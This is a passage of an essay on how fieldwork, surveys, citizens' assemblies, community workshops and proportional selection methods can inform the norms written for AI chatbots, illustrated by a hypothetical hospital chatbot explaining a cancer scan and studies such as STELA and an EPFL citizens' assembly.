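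In *New Bottles, Old Wine* (1996), Forsythe concluded that the project's software still reflected the doctors' assumptions about what patients should know, and that it might reinforce the doctors' authority over the patients it was meant to empower. The team had done the fieldwork, but much of what it had learned didn't make it into the design.

### Three objections to fieldwork

The case for using fieldwork to write AI norms has three premises and a conclusion:

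1. People follow norms that they do not or cannot state.
2. A system that breaks those norms does harm.
3. Observation can find them.
4. So fieldwork should inform the norms that developers write for AI.

The first premise is well supported. For the second, Geertz has a story set in the Moroccan highlands in 1912, which an informant told him in 1968. Robbers attacked a Jewish trader named Cohen and killed two of his visitors. A local trade pact entitled him to several times the value of his stolen goods, so he and a sheikh seized the flock of the robbers' tribe, and after long negotiations the tribe agreed to pay 500 sheep. When Cohen came back with them, French soldiers refused to believe his explanation, took him for a spy working with rebels, imprisoned him and kept the sheep. The soldiers saw a man driving sheep out of rebel territory but didn't understand the practice that made the sheep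 his, and they had the power to act on their mistake.

Polanyi's work limits the third premise. He accepted that researchers can identify some of the movements in a skill, but held that such studies "are always incomplete", because a learner who has mastered every fragment must still discover how to combine them. An ethnographer could list everything a good doctor does when breaking bad news and still be unable to break it well herself. So observation can find some tacit norms and parts of others. That is enough to support the conclusion, which is only that fieldwork should inform the rules.

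Critics can object, first, that a practice may rest on domination. Hagerty and Rubinov describe a Saudi government app that texted male guardians about women's movements, at a time when a woman couldn't travel abroad without her guardian's consent. The app was wrong because it fitted the existing practice so well. Similarly, an ethnographer on the cancer ward might correctly report that eldest sons hear the diagnosis first, and a developer might then build a chatbot that follows instructions from eldest sons.

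An ethnographer can reply that describing a norm doesn't mean endorsing it, and that careful fieldwork also records who resists. In the Saudi case, women spoke out against the app, partly on Twitter. That is a good reply to the worry that fieldwork leads to copying whatever people do, but somebody still has to decide which norms deserve respect, and observation can't settle that. The second premise should also say only that breaking a tacit norm *can* do harm, because breaking the guardianship norm would have harmed the guardians' authority and helped the women.

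Another objection is that a new technology has no settled practice to observe. Nobody on the ward grew up with customs about what a machine may tell a dying man. People bring old norms to new machines, as Suchman's users did, but it is hard to predict which ones. The man might hold the chatbot to the rules for doctors, or he might consult it because it won't glance at his son first. Hagerty and Rubinov describe a case where such a prediction failed. Some scholars thought that Shinto beliefs about spirits made Japanese people comfortable with robots, yet most Japanese families have been unwilling to let robots care for their elderly relatives.

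Researchers can respond by studying how people use the new machine. In *Co-Constructing Alignment*, Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026) had 12 academics keep a diary of moments when a chatbot's answer didn't fit the situation, starting two weeks before a workshop. The participants experienced these moments more as unexpected replies and breakdowns in a task or social exchange than as violations of an ethical principle. An ethnographer on a ward looks for breakdowns as clues too.

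However, chatbots also help create the practice. If millions of patients read their scans with a chatbot that always explains everything, families will come to expect full explanations, and an ethnographer who arrives five years later will observe a norm that a developer's default helped produce. This is one reason to do the fieldwork early, even though there is less to observe then.

The remaining objection is that one ward doesn't represent others. Geertz agrees, calling it "palpable nonsense" to think that a typical small town contains a whole nation in miniature. He points out that anthropologists study *in* villages rather than studying villages themselves. The ethnographer can't say what share of wards work like hers, but she may discover something nobody had thought to look for, such as that a doctor's question about who has come along can serve as a warning. A survey could then measure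 how common this is.

The finding becomes dangerous when someone treats it as a fact about a people. Hagerty and Rubinov borrow the psychiatrist and anthropologist Arthur Kleinman's term "trait list" for the habit of saying that the Chinese believe one thing and Americans another. A chatbot that inferred from the man's surname that his son should hear first would be applying a trait list, and would probably do more harm than one that had no information about the ward.

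### From field notes to a written rule

Suppose the ethnographer's long account of her year includes the following observations. Before opening the file, doctors on the ward ask each patient who else has come to the appointment. If the patient answers, the doctor goes straight to the result. If a relative answers and the patient stays silent, the doctor talks about the tests for a while and waits. Patients who want to know more usually ask when the relative has gone to fetch the car. When the ethnographer asks the doctors about this, they deny having any such rule.

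A developer needs a much shorter rule, perhaps "Before explaining a serious result, ask whether the user would like a relative present." This leaves out most of what made the practice work, though it sounds faithful to the account. The doctor could see who answered her question, and she could leave the rest until next week. Her question didn't reveal the result because she asked everyone, including people with good news, whereas a chatbot following the rule would ask only when the result was serious. A patient who disliked the arrangement could wait until his son had left the room. A doctor who misjudged the situation would have to face the family.

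The developer could fix some of this, for instance by having the chatbot ask everyone who pastes in a report. But only someone who had read the full account would know the fix was needed, and each fix makes the rule longer.

Polanyi's paper suggests that the repairs would never be complete. He thought that instructions always leave a gap the pupil has to bridge, and that definitions ultimately depend on pointing at examples. Medical students learn symptoms from textbooks but learn to recognise a disease at the bedside. By the same reasoning, a developer might do better to train the chatbot on many worked cases from the ward than on a one-line rule. The chatbot might well pick up the pattern, but people would lose the main advantage of a published constitution, which is that they can read a norm and object to it.

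Colonial governments in Africa also turned custom into written rules, with courts to enforce them. British officials governed partly through local custom, and those who decided cases wanted it in writing. The anthropologist Isaac Schapera, who had been doing fieldwork among the Tswana since 1929, compiled *A Handbook of Tswana Law and Custom* (1938) at the request of the administration of Bechuanaland, now Botswana. It carefully recorded differences between Tswana groups and changes that chiefs had introduced, but a handbook presents rules as settled. When John Comaroff and Simon Roberts studied Tswana disputes for *Rules and Processes* (1981), they found that people used norms as arguments, choosing the ones that helped their side and contesting how they applied.

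The historian Martin Chanock described a worse outcome in *Law, Custom and Social Order* (1985), on colonial Malawi and Zambia. He argued that much of what the courts enforced as ancient custom had taken shape under colonial rule. Officials learned about custom largely from chiefs and older men, who were losing control over women and over young men who could earn wages elsewhere. The chiefs and older men described a version of custom that gave them back some of that control, and the courts enforced it.

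Fieldwork on the ward could produce a similar distortion. Senior doctors and eldest sons are the most confident in explaining how things are done, and a chatbot rule based on their explanations could become the default for everyone. An AI developer has the advantage over a colonial court of being able to revise its document in months. However, the chatbot hears only from the person typing, whereas a magistrate could hear both sides before applying a custom.

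Schmer-Galunder writes that AI alignment is about where anthropology was in 1920. Anthropologists, she writes, developed their most influential concepts largely in the service of colonial administration and have spent most of a century reckoning with it. The comparison fits best where researchers infer a population's values from its ratings and never ask its members whether the inference is right.

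### Thick alignment and thick models of value

The sociologist Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, has applied Geertz's idea to AI under the name "thick alignment". According to the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Overview of the Ethics in AI Annual Lecture with Alondra Nelson*, she regards the usual technical approach as "much too narrow a response" to the challenges of AI. She wants researchers to describe how people use a system, who has power over whom, what the incentives are and what the technology means to the people it affects.

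Nelson and Green (2026), in *Thick Alignment and the Future of AI Governance*, discuss how people use chatbots for therapy and companionship, sometimes with terrible results, even though the chatbots had presumably passed some kind of safety testing. Nelson thinks developers should have anticipated such ordinary human behaviour and discussed it before release. She also mentions research on schools in New Orleans that received computers after Hurricane Katrina. The donors thought they were giving pupils the best technology available, but the pupils concluded that nobody cared enough to send teachers.

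The New Orleans example is good thick description, and testing the laptops would not have revealed what it describes. But thick alignment is a recommendation about what to study, with no procedure for turning the findings into norms. Nelson's best-known attempt at public engagement, the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, relied on consultation. Her team published an email address, held online discussions and set aside two hours every Tuesday for anyone who wanted to talk. People who come to such meetings can already put what they want to say into words.

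In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) ask what form a value should take once someone has found it. They criticise preference data for recording what people chose but not why. They also criticise plain-text documents such as the Model Spec for lacking the structure to separate a lasting value from a slogan or to support reliable reasoning from one case to the next. One of their examples is an automated moderator that bans members of minorities for reclaiming slurs. They propose "thick models of value", structured representations that would link a value to its reasons and its social setting.

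Such a model might help with the one-line rule about relatives. If the rule included its purpose, which is to let a patient decide how much to hear, the chatbot would be more likely to notice when asking the question defeats that purpose. Edelman and colleagues describe their approach as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations. The approach also stores what someone has already learned about the ward, so somebody would still have to go there to learn it.

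### Workshops, focus groups and interviews

Several teams have asked particular communities what good AI behaviour would mean there. In *CALMA*, Soni, Raman and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tried this with an AI history tutor for secondary-school pupils in India. Students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a group of Indian professionals chatted with the tutor, labelled its answers with whatever values they noticed and then discussed the labels. Because participants were reacting to real answers, they could sense that something was wrong before they could explain it with a principle, as people do when someone breaks a tacit norm.

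Participants labelled the same bland paragraph about Thanksgiving anything from "factual" to "racially biased". The MIT students and the Indian professionals both complained of "bias", but the students mostly meant race and cultural framing, while the professionals meant religion and colonialism. The discussions also brought out distinctions that a questionnaire might have missed. One participant thought an American pupil who asks about "the first President" should obviously be told about George Washington, but that an answer about who invented printing should also include people outside the West.

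*Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) addresses a problem closer to the hospital's. It describes Samiksha, a project that tests health chatbots in three Indian languages. The researchers interviewed representatives of five health organisations about what people ask, then paid 15 native speakers to write realistic questions. One speaker wrote that older women at home say to breastfeed a baby immediately after birth but hospital doctors prevent it, and asked what to do. In an example the researchers composed from the interviews, a woman can't speak freely to her gynaecologist "because she tells my mother everything".

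An observer in that gynaecologist's clinic might have recorded that doctors keep mothers informed, and a developer might have adopted this as the local norm. But the question shows that at least one kind of patient wants a way round it. So asking people what they would say to a chatbot can uncover what watching them in public would not, particularly when they have reason to hide their disagreement.

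Community members and two language models then rated three models' answers. The two rating models' scores correlated moderately with each other (about 0.40) but hardly at all with the community members' scores (about 0.13). Hamna and colleagues conclude that people and models judge quality differently. That may be right, but the rating models also gave nearly every answer a high score, and scores that vary little tend to correlate weakly. Either way, a developer who relied only on model ratings would miss much of what the community members noticed.

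*AI's Regimes of Representation* (Qadri, Shelby and colleagues at Google, 2023) found that South Asian participants saw an outsider's view of their cultures in AI-generated images, including stereotypes and a tendency to treat dominant groups as representative of everyone. The researchers call their work "community-centered rather than participatory" because they chose which images to show.

In a later study, *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI*, Qadri, Díaz and colleagues (2025) let participants write the prompts and decide for themselves what "good representation" meant. The participants used several criteria at once, drawing on their own experience and on how others talk about their cultures. Developers often check diversity by measuring skin tone, which may not be an important social distinction in the place the picture shows. The researchers recommend using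 such "thin" measures, which are good for finding broad patterns, alongside thick evaluations.

The five projects differ in what they asked of people:

| Project | Participants | Method | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qadri and colleagues, 2023 | 36 | Two 90-minute focus groups each, and a survey | An account of how image models fail |
| Qadri and colleagues, 2025 | 37 | Individual reviews of images, then a four-hour workshop | A method for evaluating images |
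| CALMA | 26 | Chatting, labelling and group discussion | Two lists of qualities for a history tutor |
| Samiksha | 5 organisations and 15 question writers | Interviews and paid writing | 810 test questions |
| Arzberger and colleagues | 12 | Diaries and a three-hour workshop | Ideas for chatbot interfaces |

None of these studies involved long-term fieldwork. The diaries come closest because they recorded incidents as they happened, but the participants were observing themselves and could write down only what they noticed. None of the results is a rule in a developer's constitution or Spec. Soni and colleagues suggest that others could use their lists to train a model, but they did not train one themselves, and they warn that neither group was representative.

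In 2019, after reviewing over 800 books and articles, Hagerty and Rubinov reported that researchers had done little systematic work on the social effects of AI anywhere, and they called for rigorous ethnography. Seven years later, Schmer-Galunder argued for thick alignment but described fieldwork as an "impractical" alternative to current methods.

Fieldwork is impractical for a company that wants one default for the whole world, since it can't spend a year on every ward. It is more practical for a hospital, which has only its own wards to understand and can override most of a developer's defaults. An ethnographer could help write the hospital's instructions for the AI, watch what happens when patients start pasting in their scans, and come back the following year to see whether families have changed their habits.

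## Minority values: who is counted and who is heard

An ethnographer who spent a year on a cancer ward could teach a hospital a lot about families in which relatives hear a diagnosis before the patient does. The hospital would still have to decide how much weight to give those families' view when most other people disagree. Calling them a minority doesn't settle this, because the word covers people in quite different situations.

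A minority can be a small group, a group with little power, or people who hold a rare opinion. A small group could be a community that makes up 2% of the public, in which relatives usually hear bad news before the patient does. Groups with little power can be any size. Karpowitz, Raphael and Hammond (2009), in *Deliberative democracy and inequality*, describe these groups as harder to organise and bring into policy discussions, so policymakers serve their interests less well. Women were such a group before they could vote, although they were about half the population. Someone can also lack power on one issue and have plenty on others, like a company director who becomes a patient. Someone with a rare opinion, such as a retired accountant who thinks that no machine should ever discuss a terminal illness, may not belong to any group that a pollster would think to count.

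Surveys mostly fail small groups, because they include too few members to support reliable conclusions about them. Deliberation mostly fails groups with little power, whose members may attend but speak less or persuade fewer people. Rare opinions disappear when organisers keep only what most people accept, as they do in an assembly's recommendations or a ranking by group-aware consensus. Ethnographers can notice people in all these minorities, but can't tell how many others are like them, and may get them into trouble.

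### Counting small groups

A survey of 1,000 people would include about 20 members of the 2% community. If half of those 20 favoured the frank reply, the margin of error would be

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 20) ≈ 0.22

or 22 percentage points either way. The community's real level of support could be anything from 28% to 72%, so the survey couldn't show which side most members were on. Getting the margin down to five points would take about 385 members, and an ordinary random survey would need more than 19,000 participants to include that many.

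A citizens' assembly of 40 people drawn at random has about a 45% chance (0.98^40) of including nobody from a community that makes up 2% of the population. It has about a 36% chance of including exactly one member, who would have to explain the community's custom to the other 39 people alone. An assembly would need about 150 people for a 95% chance of including at least one member.

Organisers can oversample a small group, which means deliberately recruiting more of its members than its share of the population would produce. If 200 of the survey's 1,000 participants came from the community, the margin of error for the community would fall to about 7 points. To report a national figure, the researcher would then give each of those 200 a weight of 0.1 (2% of the population divided by 20% of the sample) and everyone else a weight of about 1.2 (98% divided by 80%). The national result would be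 about as precise as one from 830 people drawn at random, so its margin would rise only from 3.1 to 3.4 points.

Finding the 200 is the bigger difficulty. Screening the public at random would mean contacting around 10,000 people, so a researcher would be tempted to recruit through clinics, clubs and places of worship, which reach the members with the strongest ties to them. That sample would miss someone who left the community's church because of how it treats the dying, and weighting could not correct for that. The researcher also has to know who belongs to the group, a requirement that ruled out oversampling by race in Anthropic's 2023 exercise.

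Quotas reserve places for a group. In an assembly of 40, the proportional share of a community that is 2% of the public is 0.8 of a seat. One seat slightly overrepresents it, and three would give it nearly four times its share. The organisers could then no longer say that everyone had the same chance of selection. Karpowitz and colleagues also point to a tension between choosing people because they represent a viewpoint and asking them to be open to changing it. A woman who takes a reserved seat and comes to favour the frank chatbot may no longer speak for the families she was there to represent.

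A panel drawn only from the minority community would give the most detailed picture of what that community thinks. But it couldn't show what the whole public thinks, and outsiders might dismiss its recommendations as one side's demands.

After all this, the community still has only 2% of the vote. In *Envisioning Communities*, Bondi, Xu and colleagues (2021) compare maximising society's total benefit to training a classifier on unbalanced data, because the majority dominates the total and what happens to a small group is easily overlooked. A default that slightly helps 98 patients in a hundred and badly hurts the other two may still produce the highest total. Bondi, Xu and colleagues want the affected communities to define what counts as a good outcome. For the hospital, this would mean asking the families what harm a frank chatbot would do to them, as well as how many object.

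### Unequal voice

In the 1990s, several political theorists argued that reserving seats for people in an assembly wasn't enough to ensure they were heard. Sanders (1997) objected in *Against Deliberation* that deliberation rewards a calm, general style of argument that privileged people have practised most and that others accept more readily from them. She wanted more room for testimony, in which people tell their own story without having to show that it serves everyone.

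Iris Marion Young thought that discussions tend to value assertive speech over tentative or conciliatory speech, which favours men. She also argued, as Neuman (2026) recounts in *Justice After Identity*, that ideals of impartiality can let dominant groups present their own standpoint as universal. In the hospital's assembly, a doctor who says "every patient has a right to the truth" would sound impartial, while a woman who says "we would never do that to my father" would sound as if she were speaking only for her family, though both draw on a particular tradition.

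*Race, Voice, and Authority in Discussion Groups* (2025) gives these worries some support. It analyses 407 randomly assigned six-person groups, modelled on civil juries, that had to agree on how heavily to punish companies for harming ordinary people. White members spoke for longer than members of colour and more often mentioned the punishment they had privately favoured beforehand. The gap remained after the researchers accounted for education, income and differences in what people wanted. It was no smaller in groups with two members of colour than in groups with one, which suggests that reserving a second seat may not solve the problem.

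Groups were more likely to take up a dissenting member's view if that member was white. This probably affected what the groups talked about, because members of colour were more likely to mention fairness and the harm to victims. The data predate the Black Lives Matter movement, but the researchers think the pattern persists. The presence of minority members still makes a difference. In a 2006 experiment the researchers describe, white jurors on mock juries with two Black members were more likely to believe the defendant was innocent than those on all-white juries.

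Supporters of deliberative polls reply that good design can prevent much of this. *Deliberation & the Challenge of Inequality* (Siu 2017) analysed five American polls with 1,474 participants in 99 small groups. Four of the polls took place online, with software that queued speakers and let moderators pause them. Men and women spoke for about as long as each other. In the poll on health care and education, nonwhite participants spoke for an average of 20 minutes each, and white participants for 13.

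Small groups were also about as likely to move away from privileged participants' opinions as towards them. On average, 48% of groups moved towards the average white opinion and 54% towards that of people with degrees, although the second figure reached 71% in one poll. Groups with more white or more educated members gave fewer reasons for their opinions, contrary to what critics like Sanders would expect. (A group's total can't show which of its members gave the reasons.)

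These results are good evidence that privileged people don't always dominate. They are weaker evidence that queues and moderators prevent this. Siu, who was deputy director of the Stanford centre that studies these polls, had no unmoderated polls for comparison, and the jury-style groups, unlike poll participants, had to reach a unanimous decision.

Equal speaking time doesn't guarantee equal influence. Lupia and Norton (2017) argue in *Inequality is Always in the Room* that inequality limits deliberation even when the procedure looks equal. For example, if a speaking queue gives each participant 45 seconds, a woman may still use hers to defer to a doctor in the group.

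### Meeting separately first

People with less power could instead talk among themselves before they deliberate with everyone else, which political theorists call enclave deliberation. This could cause the group polarisation that Sunstein warned about, but he also conceded that members of low-status groups are often quiet in mixed company, and that separate discussions can produce arguments that society would otherwise never hear.

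Karpowitz and colleagues studied an enclave in 2006, when more than 40 cities in Silicon Valley were planning a shared wireless internet network. Through about 80 social service agencies and community organisations, the organisers recruited 12 people from groups with little home broadband, such as disabled people and people on low incomes. They read a briefing, questioned 11 experts at a public hearing and worked on their recommendations over three weekends. The study also had a control group of 15.

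At the start, none of the panel could say where the United States ranked among developed countries for broadband subscriptions. A month after the event, three quarters could, while the control group had barely changed. The panellists also became more aware of their differences. After the first weekend, many couldn't name anything they disagreed about, but all 12 could after the last.

One of the panellists' longest debates was about whether poor households should get free access. Some insisted on it, and others feared that a free service would be worse or that people wouldn't value it. They settled on a "free or discounted tier" with the same speed, privacy and security as the full-price service. They also made recommendations on privacy and public involvement, neither of which was in the organisers' briefing.

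The panel had only 12 members, and seven had degrees, so they may have found formal argument easier than the people Sanders had in mind. Karpowitz and colleagues acknowledge that there was no mixed panel to compare it with. Broadband was also a new issue on which few people had firm views. Families who have kept a diagnosis secret might arrive with much firmer views and a stronger group identity, which would make polarisation more likely.

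Karpowitz and colleagues give enclaves qualified support ("two cheers"), on condition that members encounter the wider public debate before and after they meet. In *Affinity Groups, Enclave Deliberation, and Equity*, Abdullah, Karpowitz and Raphael (2016) likewise treat enclaves as one part of a process that also includes more representative groups and discussions with government. The hospital could let the families meet first to work out a position, which several of them would then take to a mixed assembly. It would also have to consider power within the families. Soni and colleagues warn that group discussions can reproduce society's power differences, and suggest smaller sessions for people others might drown out, so eldest sons and their sisters might need to meet separately.

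### STELA: rules from four communities

Google DeepMind developed rules for chatbots by consulting four historically underrepresented groups of Americans separately. For *STELA*, Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024) held eight video sessions between December 2022 and March 2023, two per group, with different participants in each. The 44 participants were 12 women, 11 African Americans, 9 Latina/o/x people and 12 Southeast Asians, and each received $150.

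The researchers first asked experts on hateful speech to list themes relevant to each community. They then used one language model to try to provoke another into inappropriate replies on those themes, and chose 6 to 10 of the resulting dialogues for each session. They left out obviously harmless and very offensive dialogues because borderline cases would give people more to discuss.

Before the session, participants rated how appropriate each reply was on a seven-point scale and gave their reasons. They then discussed the dialogues for 90 minutes with a professional moderator and rated the replies again anonymously. In each community's first session, the moderator also asked what was missing from the themes, and the researchers used the answers to choose dialogues for the second session.

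In one dialogue, a software engineer from rural Southeast Asia asks about a scholarship for a doctorate, and the chatbot replies that five years in industry rule it out. A participant worried that the hasty answer could put someone off higher education. In another, the chatbot attributes the shortage of African Americans in technology to poor access to computers. A participant called this answer "partly correct" but said it ignored state administrations that "don't provide the same services to black schools".

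Two researchers, not the participants, wrote the rules. They turned each complaint in the participants' comments into a rule. For example, the comment that a reply "came off as judgmental and mean" became a rule against being rude or judgemental towards the user. Merging similar rules left 38, and outside experts checked that the wording was faithful to what people had said.

Bergman and colleagues then sorted these rules into ten categories, along with the published rules for Anthropic's Claude (57 rules), DeepMind's Sparrow (23) and Meta's Llama 2 (11). Some rules fell into more than one category, so the percentages are shares of all the labels.

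| Category | STELA | Claude | Sparrow | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial | 21.3% | 0% | 4.2% | 0% |
| Helpful | 19.1% | 4.9% | 16.7% | 6.7% |
| Humble (allows for uncertainty, avoids assumptions) | 12.8% | 4.9% | 4.2% | 0% |
| Considerate | 12.8% | 15.9% | 4.2% | 0% |
| Factual | 10.6% | 2.4% | 8.3% | 6.7% |
| Honest (including about being a chatbot) | 10.6% | 15.9% | 20.8% | 0% |
| Harmless | 10.6% | 30.5% | 37.5% | 73.3% |
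| Formal | 2.1% | 3.7% | 4.2% | 0% |
| Respects human rights | 0% | 11.0% | 0% | 13.3% |
| Defers to humanity's interests | 0% | 11.0% | 0% | 0% |

The developers concentrated on preventing harm, while the participants wanted impartial answers with more context and better sources. Some of this difference comes from the study's design. The researchers had removed the most offensive dialogues, so participants had less reason to ask for rules against them. Because the dialogues were about speech towards particular communities, participants also had little reason to mention the right to privacy or an AI that seeks power.

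Bergman and colleagues suggest that people whose experiences are often dismissed may care especially about impartiality. That is plausible, but the study held no sessions with people outside these communities for comparison. The thousand Americans who voted on Anthropic's public constitution also emphasised objectivity more than the company had. The difference may therefore be between the public and developers rather than between minorities and the majority.

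The rules that only one community raised are better evidence of what separate sessions add. Latina/o/x participants wanted the chatbot to avoid the term "illegal aliens" for undocumented immigrants. African American participants didn't want it to infer anyone's race from skin colour. A general survey might not have included a question about either issue.

Bergman and colleagues say that the process was not fully deliberative, because participants didn't have to agree, and not fully participatory, because they didn't propose rules or talk to the chatbot. The researchers also leave open whether rules from communities reduce harm better than developers' rules.

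The study dates from 2024, its sessions took place when chatbots were new to most people, and later projects have changed parts of the method. Soni and colleagues, for instance, had participants judge mostly their own conversations with the chatbot instead of dialogues that researchers had picked. *A Multilingual, Culture-First Approach to Addressing Misgendering in LLM Applications* (2025) tested community rules in use. The project used participatory design across 42 languages and dialects to write rules against misgendering (referring to someone as the wrong gender), then applied them to AI summaries of meetings. Misgendering fell in every language, and people rated the summaries more highly. This is a narrower problem than STELA's, and a wrong pronoun is easier to recognise than a bad way of telling someone he is dying.

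Another follow-up, *CommunityBench* (2026), aimed for breadth by testing 17 models on data from 6,919 Reddit communities. It found that the models had only a limited ability to infer what a particular community prefers, so developers can't yet replace sessions like STELA's by asking a model what the participants would have said.

### A fair share of the list

An online deliberation can produce hundreds of statements, and someone has to choose a short list for the developer to read. Ranking by consensus favours statements that hardly anyone objects to. Proportional selection instead aims to give a group that makes up a tenth of the participants about a tenth of the list.

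Suppose 100 people vote on which ten statements to include in a list. Ninety of them approve a dozen statements in favour of frank replies. The other ten reject all of these and approve one about letting families break the news. Choosing the most popular statements fills all ten places with statements the 90 approved, but a proportional method gives nine places to those statements and one to the statement about families.

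The basic formal version is called justified representation. If there are n participants and k places on the list, then in any group of at least n/k people who all approve the same statement, at least one person must approve something on the list. In the example, n/k is ten. Nobody has to identify the groups in advance, so the rule can protect people whom Polis would spread across its map. But the group has to be large enough, so the rule would protect the 2% community only if the list had at least 50 statements.

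The guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because if even one of the ten also approves "The chatbot should be polite", listing that statement satisfies the rule and the statement about families can be left out. A stronger version, balanced justified representation, matches every participant to one listed statement, with roughly the same number of people for each, so that a couple of popular statements can't represent everybody. *Generative Social Choice* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) applies a similar idea to the length of the text, so that an opinion shared by nine-tenths of people gets nine-tenths of the space.

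In *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation*, Hafid, Berriche and Cointet (2026) compared several ways of choosing the list. They used discussions on the Remesh platform about the right to protest, in which 105 to 307 Americans answered each question. One method picked the most popular statements. Bridging followed Remesh's usual approach of scoring each statement by its lowest support in any group, in this case political groups. A diversity method selected statements to cover the whole range of opinion, and three others used justified representation, including a new version that also avoids near-duplicates. For each list, they then counted how many participants approved of none of its statements.

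On controversial questions, the methods based on justified representation generally left the fewest people out on lists of only two or three statements. Picking the most popular statements did no better than picking at random, and sometimes did worse, probably because popular statements tend to appeal to the same people. Bridging fell in between on this measure but was best at finding statements with support in every political group. The diversity method covered the range of opinion best, and on somewhat longer lists it could leave fewer people out than justified representation. The main pattern also appeared in votes from 174 five-person groups in a British online assembly, though the researchers couldn't test bridging there.

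These results are less encouraging for very small groups. When the list has three statements, justified representation protects a group only if it includes at least a third of the participants. Hafid and colleagues acknowledge that a novel but very unpopular opinion can still be left out. Participants on Remesh also voted on only a few statements each, and a model estimated the rest of their votes. Such a model could easily be wrong about people who resemble the majority on everything except one question, such as how to tell a father he is dying.

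Consensus and proportionality suit different documents. A report to developers can, and often should, contain contradictory statements because, as Neuman warns, a single moderate answer can hide several groups with incompatible values. But the chatbot has to act when the man pastes in his scan. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) applies proportional representation to training models on people's preferences, but each patient still gets one reply. If the chatbot were frank nine times out of ten because 90% of people wanted frankness, chance would decide which patients got a frank reply. The developer could make better use of the proportional list by noticing that some families follow a different norm and writing a rule that works for both groups, such as asking every user how much they want to know.

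Neither approach offers much help to the accountant with the rare opinion. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) describes proportional selection as "representing people, not ideas", so a position is included only if enough people hold it, however good the argument for it. Karpowitz and colleagues point out that in the early 1800s most Americans saw the abolition of slavery as an extreme position. Organisers can at least publish every statement alongside the short list, so that readers can still find a good argument with only one supporter. An AI-written summary is a poor substitute, because research described in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) found that such summaries systematically underrepresent minority perspectives.

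### People who stay away

Surveys and assemblies depend on people accepting invitations. An undocumented immigrant may avoid any form that asks for a name, and a daughter nursing her father can't spare a weekend for an assembly. An ethnographer can visit them when it suits them, and can learn from them even if they have no opinion about AI. On a hospital ward, an ethnographer might notice that some relatives never come during visiting hours, and learn that they work nights or are afraid to show identity documents at the desk.

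Getting this close to people also puts them at risk. STELA's participants went by two letters of their choice, and the researchers didn't know their names. An ethnographer knows people's names, homes and routines, and changing the names in her account does little to hide them when it describes a single ward. A nurse who reads about a family of six whose eldest son drives a night bus will know who they are. The account may also reveal an arrangement that has survived only because managers haven't noticed it, such as a nurse telling relatives first. If the hospital then forbids this, the families will be worse off for having taken part.

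*Density-Guided Response Optimization* (2026) describes a way to train a model on what an online community appears to accept, without sending a researcher or asking members to rate anything. This could capture the norms of people who would never join a panel. But the model learns from what remains after moderators have removed posts and unhappy members have left, so it may pick up the values of whoever holds power. The researchers also worry that others could exploit a community's data, and they recommend consulting people in sensitive communities, such as mental health forums, before using the method.

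Relatives of dying patients may write frankly on a forum because they think only people like themselves are reading. An ethnographer can ask their permission, let them remove a passage, or leave a practice out of her account if publishing it would hurt the people who rely on it. If she leaves it out, the chatbot's norm would not reflect that practice, but some families may prefer this to the hospital finding out.

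## Studies that put two methods to the same question

Suppose survey respondents say the hospital's chatbot should explain the man's scan, and assembly members say it should wait for his family. Deliberation may have changed the members' minds, but the assembly may also have attracted different people or answered a different question. Most claims that one method beats another rest on evidence that can't separate these explanations. A few studies come closer because they kept the question or the people roughly the same.

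### A Swiss survey and the assembly drawn from it

In 2025 the AI Center at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, ran a survey and a citizens' assembly on AI in French-speaking Switzerland, and recruited the assembly from the survey's respondents. According to the center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the organisers wrote to 7,000 people whom the Federal Statistical Office had picked at random. Of these, 734 filled in the questionnaire, 177 volunteered for the assembly and 40 took part, over two weekends in November.

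Respondents agreed most about transparency, with 90% thinking that AI systems should always tell users they are dealing with a machine and 2% disagreeing. Asked to pick up to two of six priorities for Swiss AI policy, 68% chose protecting personal data. The report gives the other five priorities only as shares of all answers, which convert to about 41% of respondents for ethical guidelines and transparency, 40% for preventing dangerous or uncontrolled AI, 17% for protecting workers, 12% for the economy and 10% for equal access.

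The assembly produced 20 proposals under five issues (the English translation prints only 19). Work and access, which few respondents had picked, each became a separate issue, and members wanted to tax companies whose AI causes lasting job losses. They grouped data protection with cybercrime and good practice. They wrote no proposal specifically about uncontrolled AI, though they called for limits on AI systems making decisions by themselves in their preamble. They also didn't propose that chatbots identify themselves, perhaps because nearly everyone supports that rule and it seemed too obvious to discuss.

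Members also raised subjects that weren't in the questionnaire. They wanted a label certifying work as human-made, and a right for authors to refuse to let AI use their work. They also asked for more public money for sports clubs, scouts and theatres, so that people would keep meeting each other in an "all-AI" world.

The questionnaire and the assembly asked for different things, so comparing their results doesn't show that deliberation turned people's attention from data protection to jobs and scouts. According to EPFL AI Center's *AI, good servant, bad master*, the questionnaire was mostly about how people use and perceive AI. The assembly had to choose five issues and aim for the same number of proposals on each, so the number of proposals doesn't show which issue mattered most. Members had also heard from experts, which the respondents had not. The AI Center's co-director gave the introductory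 talk, which covered open AI models and Swiss projects. The members later asked for long-term funding for AI research and named EPFL and the Swiss Apertus project among the possible recipients. The talk may have convinced them, or they may have named the examples they remembered.

The people were not quite the same either:

| | Respondents (734) | Volunteers (177) | Members (40) |
|---|---|---|---|
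| University or applied-sciences degree | 44.0% | 49.2% | 37.5% |
| Left (0–3 on a scale from 0 to 10) | 25.8% | 27.3% | 29.7% |
| Centre (4–7) | 63.0% | 65.8% | 62.2% |
| Right (8–10) | 11.2% | 6.8% | 8.1% |

People with degrees were more likely to volunteer, and people on the right less likely. The organisers then drew lots among the volunteers, giving better odds to underrepresented groups. This more than reversed the surplus of graduates, since the target was the general population rather than the respondents. It did less to correct the political balance. Only 37 members gave a political position, and three of them (8.1%) were on the right. The lottery also could not select any of the nine in ten people who never answered the letter. The EPFL AI Center thinks the technical subject may have put off people who felt they knew little about AI.

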